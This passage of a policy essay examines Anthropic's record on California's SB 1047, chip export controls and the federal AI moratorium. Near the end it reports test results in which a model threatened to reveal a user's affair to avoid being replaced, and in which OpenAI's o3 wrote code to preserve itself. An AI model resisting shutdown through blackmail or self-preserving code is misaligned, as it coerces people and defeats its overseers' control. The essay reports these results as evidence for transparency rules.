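In February, the bill let the attorney general seek a fine for any breach, but a court order only for harm or an imminent threat. By August, a fine required harm or imminent risk, while a court could issue an order under California's usual test of whether a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* centred its summary on the fines and noted that, short of critical harm, a careless developer faced only injunctions. CIO Dive reported that the final bill kept the same percentages for fines but applied them to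 the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine for a first violation would be at most $10 million.

The legislature restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state pursue a company that lied about its safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. According to Calvin, the August text let a court issue an order against such a company, but allowed a fine only if the lie caused harm or an imminent risk.

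Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. They replaced the Division's planned guidance for auditors with binding rules and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misreported their findings. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required annual outside audits from January 2026, two years earlier than the June proposal. It kept the shutdown duty, which Anthropic had not asked to remove. It also still barred developers from releasing a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, or using such a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

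Anthropic clearly influenced the text. Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he believed he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". But Calvin credited the objection to uniform pricing to start-ups and larger companies, and parts of the rest to academics and open-source developers. Some of the amendments would probably have come without Anthropic, but the new structure, in which a company's own plan is the test of its care, is so close to the July letter that it is hard to credit anyone else with most of it.

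### A cautious letter and a veto

In Amodei's letter to Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill was substantially improved, "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. It listed three benefits. Companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, when some still had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. The threat of liability would push companies to make their plans effective. They would also have to invest in the science of preventing catastrophes, rather than only in stronger models.

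Amodei also told Newsom that companies like his could probably manage the burden of complying, an assessment only a developer could give. He expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

His main remaining worry was that the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". He also found the rules for auditors ambiguous and thought they might distract from the bill's core. The legislature had not changed the customer checks, the reporting deadline or the whistleblower rules. He thought all of these problems were manageable if the state used its powers sensibly. He partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, writing that they had underestimated the downsides of unnecessary burdens until very late.

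Most of the other large developers opposed the bill. OpenAI took no public position at first but came out against it on 14 August, the day before the amendments. According to The Nation (2024), OpenAI argued that serious AI risks were a national security matter and should be left to the federal government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow progress, The Verge reported. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Anthropic made a similar complaint about unwritten guidance, but Meta drew a much more hostile conclusion from it. Google later thanked Newsom for the veto. The exceptions were Elon Musk's xAI, which supported the bill, and Microsoft, whose lobbyist told The Nation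 that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

Members of Newsom's own party also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, after the amendments, to say that the bill still had "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed it as well. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day.

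Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something basic, without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted any law to rest on evidence about where AI was heading. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

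Newsom did not mention the industry's opposition, which the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) put in its headline. Governors give the reasons they are willing to defend, so companies' lobbying might have mattered more than his veto message suggests. Still, Anthropic's amendments did not address his stated objections. Anthropic's version kept the $100 million threshold and would have let the state raise it but never lower it, so it would also have missed the small, dangerous models that Newsom said he feared. It did no more than Wiener's version to account for how people used a model. It also relied mainly on liability after a catastrophe, although Newsom said he could not wait for one before acting.

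### The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill

Critics of Anthropic's conduct have two complaints, that the company weakened a good bill and that it then supported the result only half-heartedly.

There is plenty of evidence for the first. Zeff's headline said that California had weakened the bill, "taking advice from Anthropic", and he reported that the state ended up with less power to hold AI labs to account. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and the power to fine a developer for carelessness before it caused harm or imminent risk. Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google and Meta, also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Membership does not prove that a company shares all of a trade group's positions, but Anthropic was lending its name to a group fighting a bill that Anthropic said it wanted to rescue.

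The complaint about half-hearted support is also largely fair. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account written after the veto, described Anthropic as having "dithered" before coming out in favour. Even that overstates Anthropic's support. In his August letter, Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He wrote that he wanted to inform the governor's decision, gave about as much space to the bill's problems as to its benefits, and ended with general advice that would apply whether or not the bill became law. The letter offered Newsom reasons to sign and reasons to veto. A year later, when it endorsed a different California bill, Anthropic wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", although it had said in 2024 that the amendments greatly reduced its worries about such mandates.

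In Anthropic's defence, it had promised nothing in return for half of its amendments, and its message to Newsom had some value. It was the only leading developer at the time to tell him that a law binding it was affordable and probably beneficial. If Anthropic had only wanted to defeat the bill, it could have kept quiet or sided with TechNet.

The most damaging version of the criticism, that Anthropic's amendments deprived California of a stronger law, is very unlikely to be true. Newsom would not sign the milder bill, so it is hard to believe he would have signed the harsher one. Someone could still argue that an early, unqualified endorsement of Wiener's original bill would have changed the politics, which is impossible to test. But the original would have faced the same objections from Newsom and stronger ones from the companies.

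### Amodei's account

Amodei gave his own version in December 2026, in a long post replying to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI. Bullock had said that Anthropic was good at talking about safety laws but that people should now judge it by its actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 published a translation of the whole post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026).

By this account, Anthropic quickly concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Amodei did not count Anthropic, which had about 500 staff, as large. He writes that the large companies hated the bill far more than they usually hate legislation, and that the original had no chance of becoming law. So he looked for a compromise, spending many hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He read it repeatedly, asked other companies about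 their concerns, and studied the views of sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, as well as laws in other industries. He sketched several alternative structures and discussed them with Wiener's team. Anthropic's lawyers turned one into formal amendments, and he wrote most of the July letter.

Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic would not give up more. He also called Newsom to repeat the position in the August letter. He says an investor made an extreme, mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

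The documents from 2024 support a good part of this. The July letter proposes a different structure for the bill and argues that removing the provisions outside the bill's core would win over more of the opposition. The August letter already blames the bill's supporters for taking that opposition too lightly, so Amodei did not invent the strategy afterwards to excuse a weak performance.

The record gives less support to the claim that the plan almost worked. The Verge reported that some companies muted their criticism after the amendments, which loosely fits his account. But OpenAI went from silence to open opposition as a compromise was taking shape, and Google welcomed the veto. He is the only source for the phone call, the private lobbying and the investor's threat. If the threat happened, it is evidence that Anthropic took a risk by not opposing the bill, but not evidence of whether its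 approach was effective.

Amodei's central claim, that the bill needed one large AI company to be neutral, is hard to test with a single veto. Microsoft was officially neutral in August, according to its lobbyist, and xAI supported the bill. If either counts as a large AI company, the bill met his condition and failed anyway. Amodei could answer that a neutral company that would prefer a national law isn't much help, or that he thought neutrality was necessary but never said it would be enough. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave his claim with little support from this case. Members of Congress from Newsom's own party were also pressing him to reject the bill, and an AI developer's neutrality would not have removed that pressure. Later bills make it easier to judge whether such a law needs a neutral company.

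Amodei also blamed the AI safety community, which he thinks pushed a bill that was too strong, made it a tribal cause on social media, and so helped build the anti-regulation coalition that dominated 2025 and 2026. He may be partly right, but he offers no evidence that a gentler bill would have kept that coalition from forming. The companies and investors behind it had their own reasons to organise, and they rejected the gentler bill too. Brookings' list of misrepresented provisions also suggests that some opponents were objecting to things the bill did not say, which better drafting would do little to prevent.

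Amodei's frankness about drafting brought a new complaint. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported that his post had drawn almost 1.9 million views and many hostile replies, including one asking why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws. Amodei wrote that he had read about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, before deciding that the charge made little sense for AI. The charge fits some of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, such as the one on whistleblowers, better than others. A company trying to keep out smaller rivals probably wouldn't have asked for a law that applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

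Anthropic therefore did influence SB 1047, but the bill never became law, so that influence can't offset any of the speed Anthropic was adding to AI development in 2024. Any credit has to come from what followed, chiefly SB 53, the transparency law that Wiener got passed the next year, which kept much of what Anthropic had called SB 1047's "safety core".

### Fines before harm or liability after it

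Anthropic had a serious argument about how to regulate a new technology, and it deserves an answer on its merits.

The best reason to prefer liability is that companies know more than regulators. In 2024 nobody in the California government had trained a frontier model, and the guidance that developers would have to consider had not been written. Fining a company for failing to give "reasonable assurance" against an unprecedented disaster would therefore have been arbitrary. Liability avoids that problem because the state only has to make disasters expensive for the people who can prevent them, and does not have to know the right precautions in advance.

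Liability works poorly, though, for the disasters that SB 1047 was about. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion of damage. On average, that risk costs the world $500 million, but it costs the company's owners only $20 million, because the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it has. If liability is their only reason to be careful, they will spend up to $20 million to remove a risk that is worth $500 million to remove. This gap widens as the catastrophe gets larger, and a bad enough catastrophe may leave no court to hear the case. Anthropic suggested in August that regulating insurance might help, but insurers can go bankrupt too.

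The deterrent effect of liability also depends on companies taking the danger seriously. Anthropic thought its plan should appeal to honest sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but doing so would endanger other people too. A safety law most needs to reach developers that wrongly think their models are harmless, and those developers will not fear a lawsuit.

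Anthropic admitted to Newsom that if the law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Its July proposal let the state step in when a catastrophe was imminent, but gave it no way to act on a bad plan while there was still time to improve it. A company could publish a plan with weak tests, follow it, and stay within the law until the danger was obvious.

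The August text was better than both the original and Anthropic's version. It dropped the fines for breaking standards that did not exist, and in that respect Anthropic improved the bill. It kept outside audits and the attorney general's power to ask a judge to stop a developer that was not taking reasonable care. That power probably mattered more than the fines, because $10 million is not much to a company that expects to earn billions from a model. The attorney general would have had to convince a court, which also addressed much of Anthropic's fear of a capricious regulator.

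Amodei has since come to a similar view, arguing in a December 2026 post that an agency with arbitrary power to block models may become lax about what it approves, while one that has to justify itself in court tends to be more rigorous. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the company wanted California to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Anthropic can fairly say it predicted this, because it told Newsom in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. But it also said in that letter that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, so a state that followed Anthropic's timetable could have had dangerous models before it had the power to stop them.

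## Chip export controls, 2025–2026

Anthropic has usually wanted stricter controls on AI chip exports than the US government was willing to impose, whereas it wanted a lighter version of SB 1047 than the one Wiener had written. The export controls mainly limit Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and the Chinese companies that want to buy them. They impose little on Anthropic, so its support for them is weaker evidence of a willingness to accept limits than its offer to take on liability in California.

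### How the controls work

Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, applied a presumption of denial until January 2026. Under that presumption, an application had little chance of success, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

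Export thresholds encourage chipmakers to design chips just below them. The 2022 rules limited a combination of computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. The US government closed that loophole in 2023. The H20, which was still legal in early 2025, is poorly suited to training a model but good at inference, or running a trained model.

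Chips can also reach China through other countries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, to control sales worldwide. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the rule as a shift from simply restricting China and a few other countries to regulating who could import chips, how many, and where they could use them. The rule placed few restrictions on close allies (Tier 1), some limits on most countries (Tier 2), and strict limits on adversaries (Tier 3). It targeted a common smuggling method, in which a shell company in a third country buys chips legally and sends them on to China.

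### What Anthropic asked for and what Washington did

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones on some tasks at a lower cost. Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent, and some commentators concluded that US chip export controls had failed. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the controls now mattered more. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. He argued that companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so they still want as many chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He wanted better enforcement and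 a ban on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic asked the White House for tighter controls in March. In April, the Trump administration stopped H20 sales. Anthropic applauded that decision in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted on 29 April, and asked the government to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it. The rule let buyers in Tier 2 countries order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and proposed letting Tier 2 countries earn larger allowances by signing anti-smuggling agreements. Two weeks later, two days before companies had to start complying, the administration announced that it would scrap the rule.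 It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

The submission also started a public quarrel with Nvidia. Anthropic wrote in its summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia told Fortune and other news outlets that these were "tall tales" and that American firms should concentrate on innovation. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions* also quoted Nvidia as saying, "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

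Both smuggling stories were true, as Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out, but they were poor evidence. Anthropic's own footnote shows that the woman with the fake pregnancy was carrying about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. Anthropic also cited a South Korean company that sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. By Anthropic's figures, an H100 cost more than $23,000, so these were probably not the chips that train frontier models. A case in Singapore was much more relevant, because prosecutors there alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers that Anthropic said contained Nvidia chips and had gone to DeepSeek.

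Nvidia was wrong about the larger question of whether AI chips were being diverted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that same month that there was no evidence of this, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) set the two statements side by side.

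The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Anthropic objected that month in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, arguing that newer reasoning models get better results by doing more computing on each task, which takes chips with fast memory. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed. Anthropic asked the government to restore the ban, but the government later allowed a stronger chip.

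President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The easing followed his October summit with Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. For chips up to about the level of the H200, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. China could be sold no more than half as many of each chip as were sold for use in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, said in a bureau statement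 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Amodei responded five days later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted him calling the sales a big mistake and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reported the rest of the comparison, which was about bragging that Boeing made the casings. The analogy is bad because China already had capable AI, which the sales would add to, and because chips have many peaceful uses.

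In 2025, Anthropic also backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for democracies to form a coalition that would share chips and chipmaking machines among its members and deny them to adversaries. It described two pending bills as a good first step. The OVERWATCH bill would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales, and the MATCH bill would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines. The next month, critics accused Anthropic of lobbying for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amodei denied this and objected instead to selling chips to China.

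By the end of 2026, American policy was looser in some ways and tighter in others than it had been two years before. In November, the government moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Until then, Chinese companies could rent time on chips they could not legally buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole*). Amodei had said in February 2025 that renting worried him less than sales because the United States could cut it off at any time, but that at least large-scale renting would eventually have to stop.

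Nvidia's interim chief executive said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that the company had stopped shipping its powerful AI chips to China, although the H200 remained legal to sell under licence. That month, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's older chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

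It is difficult to credit Anthropic with much of the policy on chip exports. The controls began in 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. The government did what Anthropic wanted on the H20 for three months and on overseas data centres from November 2026, but nothing on the public record shows that Anthropic caused either decision. The government decided against Anthropic's position on the Diffusion Rule, the H200 and the return of the H20. Anthropic may have made the case for controls better known in Congress, or kept the rules from becoming even looser, but neither effect is visible in any law or rule so far.

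### From fewer chips to safer AI

Even if Anthropic had won every time, export controls would offset its capability contributions only if they made AI safer. In February 2025, Amodei explained how they might in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. If the United States and China are evenly matched, he said, neither will slow down, because the technology has too much economic and military value. Controls on chips could hold China back and widen the American lead. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

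A lead would also help safety laws pass. Opponents of such laws argue that if America slows down, China will jump ahead, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". On this view, chip controls remove the best objection to rules that would bind Anthropic and its American rivals. Amodei said the plan was his best guess and "may be futile".

There is decent evidence that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. He also estimated that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. Anthropic's submission cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 the computing power used to train leading models had grown fivefold a year in the United States and threefold in China. If both sides had started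 level, after three years American labs would be using 125 times as much computing power and Chinese labs 27 times as much, and the Chinese labs would need about another seventeen months to reach the same level. But Chinese growth slowed in late 2021, before the first controls came in 2022, so something else must have caused at least the start of the slowdown.

America's lead in computing power has not produced an equal lead in models. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. A year later, Google DeepMind's chief executive put China only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked above most of Anthropic's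 and OpenAI's models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If the accusation is right, Kimi K3 owes part of its strength to American models, and chip controls do not prevent distillation. The American lead has been well short of two years, though it might have been smaller still without the controls, which Amodei calls a major reason for it.

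The rest of the plan depends heavily on the size of the lead, because six months of caution would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but most of an eight-month one. By September 2026, Amodei wanted more time than that. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, and that companies could coordinate a slowdown without giving up the American lead. With Chinese models only months behind, slowing down that much while keeping the lead would require either much tighter controls than the government has been willing to keep or for China to slow down too.

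A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American companies. If Anthropic spends six months on safety and OpenAI does not, OpenAI gains six months. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei answered that one law could bind all the American companies. In September 2026, he acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult and would need the government's support. The plan therefore depends on further government action, which chip controls might make easier to secure but could not guarantee.

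The evidence is weakest for the claim that anyone would use the time for safety. In its April 2025 submission, Anthropic described the dangers of powerful AI, including biological weapons, but argued for the controls as a way to extend American dominance. It did not propose using any of the lead to proceed more cautiously. The DeepSeek essay likewise presented a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies as the goal. This made tactical sense, since an administration that wanted to win a race was unlikely to welcome a plan for slowing down. But it also meant that the government could have agreed to everything proposed without committing itself to any safety measures.

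Anthropic did not slow down either, and METR found that it had sped up. If Amodei is right that a pause made little sense in 2023, saving the lead for a later pause could have been sensible, but that plan fails if the lead shrinks in the meantime. As part of his case for controls, he told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that the United States would need to do some of both. If Washington allows the chip sales, anyone who accepts this reasoning and still wants to stay ahead has to accelerate more.

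### Who gains from the controls

Nvidia accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*. Anthropic does stand to gain from export controls. Chinese labs sell cheap models that compete with Claude, and fewer chips would mean fewer and weaker competitors. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are also available to American buyers, and Anthropic complained in its submission that chip supply was limiting American labs. The government was concerned enough about supply to make H200 exporters certify that American customers would not wait longer.

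Both Anthropic and Nvidia have money at stake in this dispute, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips is at least as obvious as Anthropic's interest in the controls. A company can profit from a good policy, so Anthropic's motive doesn't determine whether the controls are wise, but it does mean that Anthropic's support carries less weight than it did on SB 1047.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude, wherever those companies operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was a substantial sacrifice, since the growth Anthropic later reported implies revenue of only about $2.6 billion for the first nine months of that year. The restriction probably did more to keep Anthropic's policy consistent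 than to slow China, because the customers could switch to other models.

Anthropic also criticised Nvidia, a company on which it depended. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November 2025 that they planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Amodei made his North Korea comparison two months later. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own exports by blocking foreign access to its newest models (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

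Anthropic's pursuit of money from the Persian Gulf is harder to reconcile with its position. In its April 2025 submission, Anthropic warned that foreign governments would offer hundreds of billions of dollars to get AI infrastructure built on their territory. In July, WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September.

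Amodei's defence was that authoritarian governments gain dangerous power from having the chips and data centres, and that a purely financial stake gives them neither. The distinction is partly sound, since a minority shareholder can't use its shares to train a model. But he also admitted in the message that investors who might put in more money later would gain some soft power over the company, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. If Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to have influence, and needs authoritarian money to be there, then any calculation of the offset should count its dependence on that money as a drawback of the strategy.

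### How China responds

Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell to China creates demand for Huawei. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that the controls may be speeding up China's AI progress, because its engineers are learning to do more with fewer chips. Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chipmaking in ten to fifteen years, but he thinks this hardly matters because the decisive period will come by 2030 at the latest. His argument depends entirely on this forecast. If powerful AI takes until 2040, the controls will have helped to build a Chinese chip industry in time for it.

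Anthropic also doubts that selling chips would make China give up on making its own, and it has good evidence. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, quoted Xi telling senior officials in April 2025 that China lacked "key core technologies" and had to face up to the gap. When Washington offered the H200, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" it (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). A government that turns down good American chips to protect its own chipmakers will not abandon those chipmakers because more American chips are on offer. Huawei was also still far behind in early 2025. Huawei's newest chip did only 14 percent more computing per watt than its 2019 model, while Nvidia's had improved by 167 percent since 2020, according to Anthropic's submission.

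Smuggling is a less serious objection than its prominence suggests, because frontier AI needs so many chips. Amodei argues that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion, and that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. Legal sales have been much larger than any known smuggling case. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, about thirty times the value of the alleged Singapore fraud. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, raised the harder problem that China could steal the first very powerful models instead of training its own. Even then, the commenter added, China might lack the chips to run them on a large scale.

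The controls may also make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits to AI. Amodei's September essay called for both coordinating with authoritarian governments and keeping the American lead, and China's state-run Global Times responded angrily. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) republished the criticism. Such a response is predictable from a state newspaper, but a country that is behind does have little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it behind, and it may see safety talks as another way of holding it back.

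Amodei replied in the ChinaTalk interview that the race would happen by default and that only compelling evidence of danger would change either government's mind. He understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and found little interest. That may be right, but it was a second-hand account of a few meetings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wanted Anthropic to stop building more capable models, also sees a safety role for export policy. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) linked chip controls to a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. Governments that know where the chips are could more easily check that nobody was breaking such an agreement. Anthropic's submission on the same rule, sent two weeks earlier, presented the controls as a way for America to win.

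## The first attempts at federal preemption, 2025 to spring 2026

In spring 2025, while Anthropic was asking the Trump administration for tighter chip controls, it was also lobbying Congress against a measure the administration wanted. The measure, a clause House Republicans had added to President Trump's tax and budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Stopping a bad law can count as an offset, as passing a good one can, but Anthropic was one of many opponents of the clause, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon.

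### A ban with nothing in its place

When Congress overrides state laws, it normally replaces them with a national rule, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The moratorium came with no replacement, which Congress had never really tried before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The original House text barred states and local governments from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* points out that this included laws already in force. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 such laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

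No state yet had a law in force on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but New York and California were working on bills. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have required developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. In California, Wiener was working on SB 53. According to Obsolete, his earlier bill, SB 1047, had probably helped to inspire the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, first proposed a moratorium in May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature. The timing somewhat supports Amodei's complaint that SB 1047 helped to build the coalition against regulation.

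The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. By then, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Republicans had exempted state laws with criminal penalties from the bill's moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no.

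Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, every provision in a reconciliation bill has to affect the federal budget, and a ban on state laws does not obviously do so. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore proposed adding $500 million to a federal programme that pays for internet access in poorly served areas, and requiring any state that wanted a share of the money to suspend its AI laws.

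People disagreed about how much money was at stake. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that one draft would freeze the programme's entire $42.45 billion until states certified that they were complying, even if they wanted none of the new money. Cruz's side replied that the condition applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* reported. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the clause, then reopened her decision. Cruz's side then revised the text to make clear that a state risked its share of the $42.45 billion only if it took some of the new money.

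The moratorium was much weaker against the states that mattered most for frontier AI, because a big, rich state could turn down its share of the $500 million and keep regulating. Montana and New York expected similar sums from the broadband programme, but the money equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. Refusing would have been harder for a poor, rural state. In many states, the governor alone could have accepted the money and bound later governors to the deal.

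### The standard Amodei proposed instead

Amodei argued against the moratorium in a New York Times essay on 5 June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He sympathised with its aim of sparing companies a patchwork of inconsistent state laws that might weaken America against China. But he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that if Congress blocked state laws without a federal plan, the country would have neither state rules nor national ones.

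He illustrated the danger with one of Anthropic's own tests. The company had given its latest model access to a user's emails and told it that a newer one would soon replace it. The model threatened to reveal the user's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* adds that, according to the essay, OpenAI's o3 had written code to preserve itself in a test and Google's Gemini was close to being able to help with cyberattacks. The public knew about such results because the companies chose to publish them, which no federal law required.

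Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to require developers of the most capable models to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks, and to explain what they had done about the test results before release. In the meantime, states could pass their own narrow transparency laws, which a national standard could then supersede.

So Amodei opposed preemption without a federal rule to replace state laws, not preemption itself. Some of the moratorium's backers had shared that worry. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

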